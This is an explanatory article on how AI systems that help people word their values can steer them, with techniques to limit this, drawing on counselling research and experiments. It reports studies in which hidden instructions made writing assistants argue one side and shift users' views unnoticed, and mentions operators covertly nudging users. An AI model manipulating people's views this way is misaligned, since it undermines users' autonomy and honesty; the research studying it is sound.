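# Design Techniques That Limit Steering When AI Helps People State Their Values

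## What steering means when an AI helps people state their values

Value elicitation means helping a person state what matters to them by asking questions or suggesting wordings. Counsellors do it with clients who cannot decide what to do. Survey researchers do it when they ask people what a clean river is worth to them, and decision analysts do it before they compare a company's options. People now also use large language models for this. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they generate replies from patterns in a large body of text. A model can discuss a hard choice with someone for ten minutes and then write a value statement, a sentence that begins "I value". The person may then put it in a journal or base a decision on it.

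Steering is a shift in the values a person states or holds that comes from the elicitor's choices and not from the person's own reasons or experience. It can be unintentional. A model that produces the word "family" only because the word is common in writing about jobs and parents can steer a user as effectively as a model whose operator wants to promote family life. Researchers also use "steering" to mean changing which values a model expresses. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses the word this way and tests whether such changes last through a long conversation. All of its test conversations are between two language models, and the paper warns against treating the results as evidence about real users. It does connect the two meanings by noting that an operator could adjust a model's values to nudge people without their knowledge.

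Plenty of influence is welcome when people are working out what they want. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes people looking for cues about what they want in a world that might be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative", and points out that counsellors and advertisers face much the same task of understanding what shapes an answer. A cue can help because people forget a good deal of what they care about. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), business students listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision, then ticked whatever applied on a longer list. In one study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and got a reminder partway through. They ticked 14.8 objectives on average, but only 6.8 of those matched anything they had written themselves. They rated the objectives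 they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for their own and 2.9 for a bogus objective the researchers had added.

So a system that relied only on people's first answers would leave out much of what they care about. But the study does not show how much prompting is safe. The researchers compiled the longer list, so the students' second answers were partly the researchers' work, and objectives for an internship are narrower than the values a person lives by.

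An AI helps someone state their values when its question or phrase makes them recognise something relevant in their own life and they revise their answer for that reason, but it steers them when they revise because a phrase was handy, came first, or sounded better than the alternative. One practical check is to tell the person how the wording came about and ask whether they would still choose it. This check can miss steering because most people whose attitudes shift while writing with a slanted AI assistant do not notice the change, according to earlier work reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026).

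### An invented example

In an invented example, a user writes to an AI system, "I keep turning down the promotion because I'd miss Thursdays with my dad, and I'm not sure that's noble or just scared." The system returns the value statement "I value family over career advancement."

The original words are what the person wrote or said about the matter before the AI supplied any content. Here they are the user's message, which contains a repeated action, a weekly appointment with one particular man, and a doubt about motive. The statement ranks two abstractions. It is a reasonable summary and may even be true, but influence entered it at four points.

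An AI can steer a user through its choice of which considerations to raise. The system framed the decision as a choice between family and career, but the user had mentioned only a single promotion, not advancement in general. Perhaps the new job means managing people, and the user would hate that. A question about money, the father's health, or whether the Thursday plans could move to Saturdays would have led to a different conversation.

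The system also influences the user through the words it supplies. It changed "Dad" to "family", which includes siblings and cousins the user may not have seen for years. It also added "over", which turns a reluctance about one day of the week into a general ranking of priorities.

The system offered one finished sentence, already in the first person, which also acts as a default. The user can accept it with a single word, but rejecting it means writing a better sentence, which is the task they wanted help with.

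Last, the system chose which remarks to follow up, and it didn't follow up the one about being noble or scared. If it had asked what the user might be scared of, the statement might have been about failure, or about time running short with an ageing parent. Instead, the statement leaves out the doubt, and the user could easily conclude that the doubt was irrelevant.

None of this necessarily makes the reply steering. The word "family" has helped the user if it reminds them of a sister whose children they also want to see grow up, but it has steered them if they accept it because it is more flattering than "scared". An observer with only the transcript cannot tell which happened.

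### The five techniques and the points they address

Five design techniques try to limit steering, and each acts on some of the four points.

- Drafting first: the person writes their own answer before they see any AI content on the question. This acts on the considerations raised and the words supplied, because the person has put down their own version of both.
- Reflection: the system replies by giving back what the person said. A simple reflection stays with their words ("You'd miss Thursdays with your dad, and you can't tell if that's noble or scared"), while a complex one adds an inferred meaning ("You wonder if you're hiding behind him"). Simple reflection acts on the words supplied, and on the choice of follow-up if it covers the whole message.
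- Contrasting formulations: the system offers two or more wordings that differ in meaning and not only in style, such as "I want to be with my father every week" and "I don't want a job I might fail at". This acts on the default, since no single sentence is waiting for a yes.
- Avoiding loaded vocabulary: the system keeps out words that carry approval or disapproval of what they describe, such as "authentic" or "selfish". This acts on the words supplied.
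- Drift audit: a person or a program systematically compares the value statement with the original words and marks what the statement keeps, generalises, drops or adds. This acts after the fact, on the words supplied and on remarks that got no follow-up.

Drift, in that last item, is the difference in meaning between the original words and the value statement.

Four of the five techniques deal with the words the system supplies. Only one, drafting first, deals directly with the choice of considerations, and its protection weakens with the system's next question. The techniques can also conflict. A faithful reflection keeps the loaded word "noble" because the user chose it, but a blanket rule against loaded vocabulary would remove it. That rule is best read as applying only to words the system introduces. Contrasting formulations weaken the default but also put new content in front of the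 person. In the example, a sentence about failing at a job raises a consideration that the user only hinted at.

Designers often try something simpler, a non-directive prompt, which tells the model to support the person's reasoning without recommending an answer or promoting a value. This leaves all four points open to steering. Rahman and colleagues observe that even a model in this role chooses which considerations to raise, frames them, and gives some more space than others.

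### Whether the person has an answer yet

Limiting influence would be easier if the user already had a settled answer and only needed to report it. Psychologists who study judgement have doubted this for decades. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Tversky and Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that values exist much as body temperature does and that people report them with some error. The second calls them as they are, as if people knew their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire, because people commonly build a preference while answering the question.

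Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein made this case earlier, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980, reprinted 1988), using the term "labile" (easily moved) values. When people do not know what they want, they wrote, questions may become a major force in shaping the reply, although researchers who study values tend to regard careful questions as neutral tools. *Knowing What You Want* lists three kinds of damage. Questions can confuse people, which adds random error. They can hint at the "correct" reply, which adds systematic error. They can also suggest that a person's opinion is clearer than it is, which produces unduly extreme judgements. "I value family over career advancement" is a fair example of the third kind, since the user had just said they were not sure.

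The experimental evidence comes from tests of procedure invariance, the principle that a person with real preferences should rank options the same way when asked in two formally equivalent ways. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for a minimum selling price for each bet, 87% of the players who had chosen the first, safer bet put a higher price on the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments designed to discredit the finding. They controlled for 13 possible flaws and still found the same reversal.

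A study by Irwin and colleagues, which Slovic describes, is somewhat closer than bets are to a decision about Thursdays with one's father. Participants chose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also gave a cash value for each. In 41% of cases, people chose the air but put the higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the nobler reasons favour clean air, whereas being asked for a price makes them think of shop prices. In the promotion example, a system could likewise ask "Which matters more to you, your father or your career?", which invites the noble reason, or "What raise would make you give up Thursdays?", which invites a calculation. The same user could answer both questions honestly and arrive at two different rankings.

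Other research qualifies these findings. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people choosing and rating apartments, and argue that underlying values can stay constant while the task changes how heavily each attribute counts. In the example, the user's attachment to the father may be firm even though its rank against the promotion changes with the question. Slovic acknowledges that reversals also disappeared in some market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though a conversation about one's father has none of those. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that a person's broad hierarchy of values changes slowly, over years, while the values active in a particular judgement depend on context. Both sides therefore accept that some answers change with the question or context, and a ten-minute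 conversation with an AI mostly elicits answers of that kind.

An unstable answer can have several causes, which call for different treatment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human judgements that developers use to train language models, separates three cases. With a constructed preference, answers vary because the person is weighing legitimate considerations that depend on context. With a non-attitude, the person has no underlying preference. In the third case, answers depend on surface wording or the order of presentation. An AI is clearly steering if its wording or ordering produces the person's answer. When the person has no preference, the danger is that the AI's sentence will be mistaken for their view.

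Refusals are ambiguous in a similar way. *What's bad is easy* says that a person who will not choose may be acting on a deeply held standard, which others should respect, or may be confused and might welcome help. The user in the example keeps refusing a promotion and has said they cannot tell which of these is the reason.

The philosopher Charles Taylor held a related view. His term "strong evaluation", which Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces to a 1976 essay, means judging one's own desires by their worth and not just their strength, such as whether they are noble or base, brave or cowardly. "Noble or just scared" is a strong evaluation in progress. The term reflects what Abbey, in *Charles Taylor*, calls his conviction that human beings are self-interpreting creatures. On Taylor's account, putting a half-formed sense of what matters into words partly shapes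 it. Whether the user comes to describe the Thursdays as devotion or as hiding will change how the Thursdays feel, and how the next offer of promotion feels. But Taylor thinks people can still describe themselves wrongly, so his view differs from that of the umpire for whom a pitch is nothing until he calls it.

If these accounts are even roughly right, we can't define steering as a departure from the person's true, pre-existing value, because often no such value exists. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that designers of environmental surveys should act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extended the metaphor in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* by calling for a "building code". The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work on informed consent Slovic summarises, argued that a doctor who frames the options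 helps construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating. MacLean gave no simple rules for how to do this.

### Three tests of success

A building code needs something to inspect. Three tests are available, and they measure different things.

Fidelity is how closely the value statement keeps to the person's original words, which anyone can check immediately by comparing the two texts. Agreement between elicitors is a test of procedure invariance. If different systems, or different questions from one system, lead the same person to the same statement, no single elicitor's habits explain the result. Endorsement is whether the person still accepts the statement on later reflection, ideally after forgetting who wrote which part. For a similar reason, Bond and colleagues waited about a week in another of their studies before asking students to rank their ten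 most important objectives, so that pride in having thought of an item would affect the rankings less. Items the students had missed at first still ranked close behind their own, at 5.8 against 5.1 on average, where 1 is the top.

The tests can conflict, as the promotion example shows. Suppose the system returns "I'd miss Thursdays with my dad, and I don't know if that's noble or scared," which is almost perfectly faithful to what the user said. A month later, the user realises that their father was a respectable excuse and that the real obstacle was a dread of managing people. They now endorse "I want work where I'm not in charge of anyone." The user considers this the better statement, even though it shares almost nothing with their original words and a drift audit would flag every part of it.

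Endorsement can also mislead in the opposite direction, because users may endorse an answer as a result of being steered towards it. "I value family over career advancement" favours the noble explanation over the scared one. The user may accept it gladly, repeat it to friends, and sincerely endorse it a year later, partly because living with the sentence has made it true in Taylor's sense.

Chatbots can agree and still steer the user. If three of them all turn "dad" into "family", their agreement shows only that they share a habit. This is a real concern, since Rahman and colleagues found that conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people's reported values in closely similar directions. Disagreement need not mean failure. One system might draw out the user's devotion and another the fear, when the user feels both.

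Fidelity is therefore most useful as a warning. A low score is a reason to show the person what changed and ask them about it. Only their answer, with the reasons they give, can show whether they discovered something about their values or the AI substituted something else.

### Random assignment and effect size

Experiments can test whether an AI shifted anyone at all. Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who do not is a poor method, because the two groups may have differed from the start. If researchers instead assign treatments at random, prior differences tend to even out, and a gap between the groups that is too large to attribute to chance points to the treatment.

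Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 200 American adults to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about another person's dilemma, or to read fixed considerations that the researchers had synthesised from the same three models. The models had a non-directive prompt that named no values. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values. Compared with the readers, those who talked with a model shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points towards personal concerns such as achievement and away from social ones.

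A reader who does not know the questionnaire cannot tell whether 0.31 points is a lot. The effect size d is easier to interpret because it divides the gap between two groups by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average. The study used the control group's standard deviation and found values of d from 0.37 to 0.51. Dividing 0.31 by 0.37 gives a standard deviation of about 0.84 points. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, a d of 0.37 puts the average person in the treated group above about 64% of the control group, and a d of 0.51 above about 69%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. By a common convention in psychology, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

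The value of d depends on what is compared and when it is measured. The control group in this study also read AI-generated text, so the figures measure what conversation adds to reading, not the effect of AI content compared with none. One task later, the gaps had shrunk to almost nothing. The value of d also can't separate steering from help, because some participants may have shifted for reasons they would recognise as their own. A system could even steer every user and still show an average shift of zero, if it pushed half of them towards "I value family" and the other half towards "I value my career", each against their own reasons.

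## Studies of counsellors and interviewers who repeat a person's own words

Counsellors and research interviewers were repeating people's words back to them, a technique called reflection, long before language models could. Some recorded the sessions and counted what happened next. Their records are a good test of whether reflection steers people, which looks less likely than with other techniques because the listener seems to add nothing.

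A reflection is a statement rather than a question. The listener picks out the separate points in what the person said, chooses which to repeat back, decides how far to go beyond the literal words, and then stops so that the person can agree, correct the reflection or carry on. The user's message in the promotion example makes three points, and a simple reflection of all three nearly repeats what the user said: "You keep turning down the promotion because you'd miss Thursdays with your dad, and you're not sure that's noble or just scared."

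A listener can make a complex reflection by "continuing the paragraph", which Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* describes as offering the client's next, still unspoken sentence. Here that might be "And without Thursdays, you'd have to find out whether you could do the job." A correct guess gives the user something that dictation would not, but if the guess is wrong, they have to notice the mistake and contradict a listener who sounds sympathetic.

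Counsellors' training favours complex reflections, the riskier kind, which add meaning to a person's words. Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues (2021), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, studied motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who have mixed feelings about changing a habit. They scored coaches on a scale that defines competence as making at least half of all reflections complex, and the coaches met that threshold with all 24 patients. They also count a lack of complex reflections among the signs of a weak session. A developer who tells a model to "use motivational interviewing" is therefore asking for a style in which adding meaning to people's words is considered a skill.

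### Choosing which words to give back

Simple reflection avoids that problem, but the system can still steer the user by choosing which of their words to repeat. Suppose it replies, using only the user's words, "You'd miss Thursdays with your dad." The user will probably go on to talk about their father. If it replies, "You're not sure if you're just scared," they will probably talk about the fear. After half a dozen such replies, the two conversations could end in different value statements, even though both transcripts would show the system only repeating what the user said.

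Carl Rogers, the psychologist who developed client-centred counselling, believed that the client alone should set its direction. Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and reported in 1966 that Rogers responded differently to different kinds of client statement. This is called selective reinforcement, where a listener responds more fully or warmly to some remarks than to others, which can encourage the person to make more remarks of that kind. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, recounts the finding and adds that Rogers was unaware of the pattern and denied it. Miller thinks this could easily happen to anyone. Transcripts can reveal such a pattern, but testing whether it influences the client requires deliberately varying the replies.

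Motivational interviewing deliberately steers clients towards change. Its practitioners listen for "change talk", the client's own statements in favour of changing, such as "I want to cut back", and for "sustain talk", statements in favour of carrying on as before. They draw out and strengthen change talk and soften sustain talk. Miller, who developed the method, explains its effect by citing research on cognitive dissonance and self-perception. People who argue for a position on something that matters to them tend to move towards it, provided they feel no obvious pressure.

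If the influence depends on people not feeling pushed, a user saying that the chatbot never pushed them is weak evidence that it did not steer them.

Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, tested part of this account experimentally. Nine graduate students in clinical psychology acted as clinicians for 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. In each session, the clinician switched between two styles every 12 minutes. In one, they drew out change talk and responded to it. In the other, they carried out a functional analysis, a more neutral assessment of the student's drinking. Change talk made up a larger share of what the students said in the first style (d = 1.19, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect). Since every student experienced both styles, differences between students cannot explain the gap. But the clinicians changed their questions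 as well as their responses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reflection. It also measured what the students said in the session, which could change without any change in how much they wanted to cut down.

*From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes* found that particular therapist behaviours predicted clients' change talk, which was in turn linked to how much they later drank. The support for this causal chain is preliminary, according to the abstract.

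Dobber and colleagues coded reflections separately from questions in 109 recorded telephone sessions between four coaches and 24 heart patients who were smoking before they went into hospital. They then calculated how often each kind of coach statement came immediately before each kind of patient statement.

| What the coach reflected | Number of reflections | Change talk next | Sustain talk next | Neutral talk next |
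|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting | 1,154 | 76% | 5% | 20% |
| Smoking | 542 | 16% | 58% | 25% |
| Both | 171 | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| Another topic | 487 | 9% | 5% | 86% |

Patients mostly kept talking in whichever direction the coach had reflected. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports the same pattern in 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia, and *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports it in clients who also had substance use problems.

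None of these three studies assigned reflections at random. Coaches reflect talk about quitting when the patient has just been talking about quitting, and people tend to stay on a subject for more than one sentence, so the percentages overstate what the reflections caused. It is harder to explain the counts in the table this way, since coaches reflected talk about quitting more than twice as often as talk about smoking, in a programme designed to get people to quit.

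One of Dobber and colleagues' cases shows how a phrase a coach adds can become part of someone's thinking. A woman who had stopped smoking after a heart attack still took an occasional puff, and described the cigarette as a pal who had helped her through stress. After the coach explained what nicotine does to blood vessels, she replied that the cigarette had been "a friend in my mind, but not for my body". The coach then compared cigarettes to a "bad friend", the kind parents warn their children about. By the fifth session she was certain she would never smoke again. She said the coach's remark in their first conversation had really hit her, and that she now told other people about it.

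Dobber and colleagues label the "bad friend" remark a reflection and present the case as an example of good practice. It probably was, since the woman had asked for help to stop smoking and a urine test at the 12-month follow-up classed her as a non-smoker. But someone who came to work out what smoking meant to them would have left with the coach's comparison, built around one of their own words.

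### Counselling without a preferred answer

Miller gives separate advice for situations in which the counsellor should not influence the choice, a stance he calls equipoise. He thinks the direction is none of his business when a person is deciding whether to have children, but he openly wants to steer a man who is injecting heroin and methamphetamine. For cases in between, he borrows a test from his colleague Terri Moyers, which is whether a waitress whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary would accept that the counsellor has no opinion. She would presumably not mind if a counsellor had no view on the promotion.

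Equipoise requires a counsellor to deliberately give balanced attention to both sides when listening, choosing what to ask about, asking for elaboration, affirming, reflecting and summarising. Most of these activities involve selecting from what the client has said, and a counsellor could do all of them unevenly without adding any words of their own. Miller spells them out because he thinks good intentions are not enough, as Truax's analysis of Rogers suggested. Prompting a model to be non-directive calls for much the same intention that Rogers had.

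The usual procedure is a decisional balance, in which the counsellor explores the pros and cons equally. Miller notes that equipoise makes no sense until there is a goal to be neutral about. His advice fits the promotion example less well, because the user could list reasons for and against taking the job, but they are troubled by their motive for refusing it. A list of pros and cons would treat "scared" as one reason against the job, but the user mentioned it as a possible explanation for all their reasons against it. Someone also has to choose the two sides, and if the system chooses them, it has framed the question.

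Giving equal attention to both sides of a choice can also change people's minds. In four experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer, considering the good and bad consequences of pursuing a real goal made undecided people less committed to it and people who had already decided more committed. Neither effect is necessarily steering, because people often have these conversations to reconsider.

A two-sided reflection also does not guarantee a two-sided reply. In the smoking sessions, patients answered with change talk about twice as often as with sustain talk, although Dobber and colleagues report that neither figure was statistically significant. The patients had joined a programme to quit, which may be enough to explain the difference.

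### When a reflection becomes a summary

After several exchanges, a listener usually stops reflecting single remarks and sums up. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk in detail, call this a formulation. Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, used the term for moments when people in a conversation state what they have been saying. "So family comes first for you" is a formulation of the promotion message. It keeps the idea that a relative matters but deletes the promotion, the Thursdays and the doubt. It also transforms one particular man into the category "family" and a series of refusals into a rule.

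A summary also can't be a complete record, because one as long as the conversation would be useless, so the summarizer's aims affect what is kept. *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* compares formulations in psychiatric and televised political interviews, and finds that television interviewers use them to clarify, transform, or challenge what a politician has said. Politicians expect this and are used to objecting, but a user who has just confided something about their father may take the same form of sentence as proof that the system was listening, and simply agree.

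*Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* (Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey, 2022) examines a transcript that a well-known textbook presents as a model of open-ended interviewing. In it, a young woman describes getting mad at her grandmother. "I never say anything when she does it," she says, because she knows how to keep her mouth shut. The interviewer sums up by telling her "you said that you think of how you hate her", then asks whether she cools off by telling herself that she will get away, and she says yes.

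According to Cairns-Lee and colleagues, the hatred, the wording of her private thoughts and the metaphor of cooling off all came from the interviewer, although the interviewer's sentence begins with "you said". They suspect that her "yes" was compliance. Soon afterwards the interviewer asks, "Do you ever talk back?" and she answers, "Sometimes". She may have remembered an exception or fitted her answer to the question, and the transcript doesn't show which. A researcher who quoted only this second answer would give a different impression of the granddaughter than her first answer does.

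### Clean language interviewing

Clean language interviewing tries to prevent this by keeping the interviewer's content out altogether. According to Tosey (2014), it originated in the work of the counselling psychologist David Grove in the 1980s and aims to let people explore their inner world through metaphors they use naturally. In *Eliciting Metaphor through Clean Language*, Tosey, Lawley and Meese (2014) brought the method into management research to study managers' work-life balance, which is about the closest topic in this literature to the promotion example.

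The interviewer asks a small set of standard questions, such as "And then what happened?" and "Is there anything else about that?", and can replace "that" with the person's own phrase. These questions rely on near-universal ideas, such as that something happens next or that there may be more to say. The interviewer may not paraphrase, but between questions may offer a clean repeat, which is an accurate recap of the person's words with nothing added.

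Cairns-Lee and colleagues describe three ways in which a question can lead. It can introduce content, meaning terms the person has not used. It can presuppose that a thing exists, or that one thing caused another, when the person has not said so. It can also evaluate, through praise, surprise or doubt. In the promotion example, replies that most people would consider harmless fall into these categories.

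| Possible reply from the AI system | What it brings in |
|---|---|
| "You'd miss Thursdays with your dad, and you're not sure that's noble or just scared." | Nothing new (a clean repeat) |
| "Is there anything else about 'just scared'?" | No new content, though it directs attention to one phrase |
| "How does saying no make you feel?" | A presupposition that refusing causes a feeling |
| "Is your father's health part of this?" | New content: his health |
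| "It's lovely that you put him first." | An evaluation, and a ranking the user never made |

Open questions can still be leading, so the usual advice to ask them is not enough. "How does saying no make you feel?" is open but leading, while "Is there anything else about that?" is not leading, even though it can be answered yes or no. A system prompt that only tells the model to ask open-ended questions would still allow the first question.

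Interviewers can check their own practice by sorting everything they said into six categories. Three are clean: standard clean questions, clean repeats, and "contextually clean" questions, which introduce the agreed topic or stay within the logic of what the person has described. Two are leading, one mildly and the other strongly. The last covers murmurs such as "mm-hmm" and remarks about the interview itself. Researchers can use the results to revise their questions after a pilot, or to flag answers that the interviewer probably led.

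The rating is useful for finding where an outside word entered a conversation, but it does not measure influence directly. A leading question is rated mild if the answer gives no sign that the person followed it, and strong if the person went along with it and there is reason to doubt that the answer was their own. Agreement therefore counts towards a strong rating, but someone who says "yes" because the interviewer guessed correctly looks the same as someone who says it to be polite. Cairns-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the person would have answered a different question.

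Random assignment avoids that difficulty for groups, though not for individuals, but the case for clean language relies on annotated transcripts and theories of presupposition. Tosey also developed the research method with practitioners, so its evaluators have tended to be people who already favoured it. There is therefore good evidence that ordinary interviewers lead interviewees far more than they realise, but little evidence on whether people would still accept the statements from their clean interviews a month later.

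Clean language also rules out help that some people need. The question about the father's health breaks its rules, but it might be the most useful question if the user had forgotten that their father's eyesight was failing. The students in Bond and colleagues' study needed outside prompting to recognise some of what mattered to them.

### Rules for a language model

The counselling studies make it plausible that an AI system could steer people by repeating their words selectively, since this requires only responding to some remarks and passing over others. They don't show how strong the effect would be. The clients in these studies were talking to a person, in most cases about drinking, smoking or medication, and often in a programme with an agreed goal. Someone typing to a chatbot about their father may care less about its approval, or may trust it more because it seems to have no stake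 in the answer. A model's unnoticed habit could also affect more people than a counsellor's, because it can recur in every conversation the model has.

A model does have one practical advantage over a counsellor, in that it can copy the person's exact words from the conversation and need not rely on memory. A system prompt that makes use of this might read:

> Repeat everything the user said about the matter, in their order and exact words, including doubts and contradictions. Do not praise or evaluate any part of it. Put any inference in a separate sentence that begins "My guess is" and quote the words it is based on. Then ask which part they want to say more about.

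Quoting the user verbatim prevents the change from "dad" to "family". The quotation should also keep small joining words, since replacing "and" with "because" adds a cause the user may not have had in mind. A simple program can check the rule by searching the user's message for each quoted phrase, except where pronouns have changed.

Covering every strand of a message guards against selective reinforcement, and doubts need a specific mention because a model is most likely to drop them when it tidies up a message. This is harder with longer messages. If a user writes six paragraphs, the system has to choose what to repeat. It should briefly list the topics in the user's own phrases and ask which to carry forward, rather than pick the two that sound most like values. The ban on praise also helps prevent selective reinforcement. A system that answers the Thursdays with "that's beautiful" and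 the fear with "okay" has reinforced the first, even if it quotes both accurately.

The "My guess is" rule still allows complex reflection, because banning inference would remove much of what makes a good listener useful. In the example, the system could write, "My guess is that the new job itself worries you, because you said 'just scared'." The user can see which words are theirs and can reject the guess without having to separate it from their own account. The label may not help much when a guess is flattering. A user would find it hard to reject "My guess is that you're a deeply loyal person", even if the system put the user's own words in quotation marks.

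Asking users which part they want to say more about lets them choose the follow-up, but they may still pick the comfortable part. The person in the example could talk at length about Thursdays and never return to the fear. The system can then quote what they said about the fear once more, without pressing further.

With any prompt of this kind, each verbatim repetition makes the user's first explanations look more like the complete list. Here the user offered two, noble or scared, in a quick first attempt. If Taylor is right that describing a half-formed feeling partly shapes it, repeating the first description may help fix it in place before the user has tried another.

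Researchers have begun to build some of these rules into AI interviewers. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that simulates how a conversation might continue before it picks the next question. The website Clean Language notes that the team used Cairns-Lee and colleagues' cleanness framework. In a study with 70 experts from seven professions, the system drew out new insights that other people in the field considered valid, and specialists in qualitative research rated it as more responsive and better at probing. The system's stated objective is to cover a list of topics, discover unexpected themes and keep the interview's cost down. A system could meet this objective and still lead people, because a phrase that an interviewee adopts from the interviewer can also count as a theme.

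A fairly simple experiment could test reflection itself. People would send a model messages that contain two strands, such as the Thursdays and the fear. The model would choose one strand at random, repeat it word for word, and ask the person to go on. Each person would then write a value statement without further help. If the statements followed whichever strand the model had repeated, the selection would have to be the cause, because the model would have added no words of its own.

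## Experiments on AI suggestions shown while people write

Autocomplete suggests the rest of a sentence while the person is still deciding what to say, whereas a counsellor waits for a client to finish a sentence before reflecting it. If the user in the promotion example typed "I keep turning down the promotion because" and paused, the words "family comes first for me" might appear in grey after the cursor, and one key press would accept them.

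Autocomplete is easier to study than counselling because researchers can randomly assign the suggestions each person sees. In the best-known experiments, people write about public issues, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, with assistants that researchers deliberately slanted.

### How far a slanted assistant moves people

Much of this research goes back to an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested text whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. A hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media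 is good for society when assisting one group, and that it is bad when assisting the other. When this instruction appeared only at the start, the model's suggestions supported the writer's view if the writer argued firmly against the assigned position, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

People who used the supportive assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in their posts that social media is good, and those who used the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad (d = 0.5 for the average opinion in a post). The effect on what people said they believed was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the supportive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a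 similar amount (d = 0.19).

Some participants were probably just hurrying, since the slant was strongest in posts written in less than 160 seconds. But it was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes (d = 0.34), and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. The assistant had slightly shifted these answers too. To keep a record of what a user originally thought, a system should therefore save the user's original words rather than rely on the user's memory.

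Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested the idea on several issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. They preregistered both, committing to their plans before collecting the data. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In an example from the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

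Afterwards, participants rated their position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). On average, those who had used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not, about an eighth of the distance from no to yes. That average rightly includes people who accepted none of the suggestions, because dropping them would undo the random assignment, but it doesn't show that they moved as far as everyone else.

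To test whether the arguments alone changed people's attitudes, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some participants the assistant's suggestions as static text. The assistant shifted attitudes more than the static text did, so the arguments can't explain the whole effect. Rahman and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared chatting with reading.

Few participants noticed the slant in the suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI support called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that people were worst at spotting a slant they shared. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. A person still working out their values may have no firm view that a suggestion could contradict, and so lack the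 most obvious clue that it is slanted.

### How a suggestion gets into someone's own writing

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between seeing a suggestion and changing one's mind. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted GPT-3 assistant, then immediately played each session back and asked what the person had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 462 of them by people writing without AI. Because this analysis reuses the earlier experiment's data, it explains that result in more detail but doesn't replicate it.

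They use the interviews to describe a three-stage process they call reactive writing. In the first stage, attention capture, a suggestion interrupts someone who has paused to think. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." He started typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

In the logs, people took an average of about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds, compared with 72 seconds in a simulation of when suggestions would have appeared to the unaided writers. People probably spent most of the difference reading and judging them.

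In the second stage, agreement-governed inclusion, writers stop asking what they think about the topic and instead ask whether they agree with the suggested sentence, which is a much easier question. Many participants accepted text that merely didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the positives of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they had no control over which ideas were suggested.

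In the third stage, post-hoc personalisation, writers adapt the suggestions they have accepted. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt it needed a reason, and went on to write about their own life. Others shortened a suggestion or changed "however" to "but". These edits usually left the framing intact.

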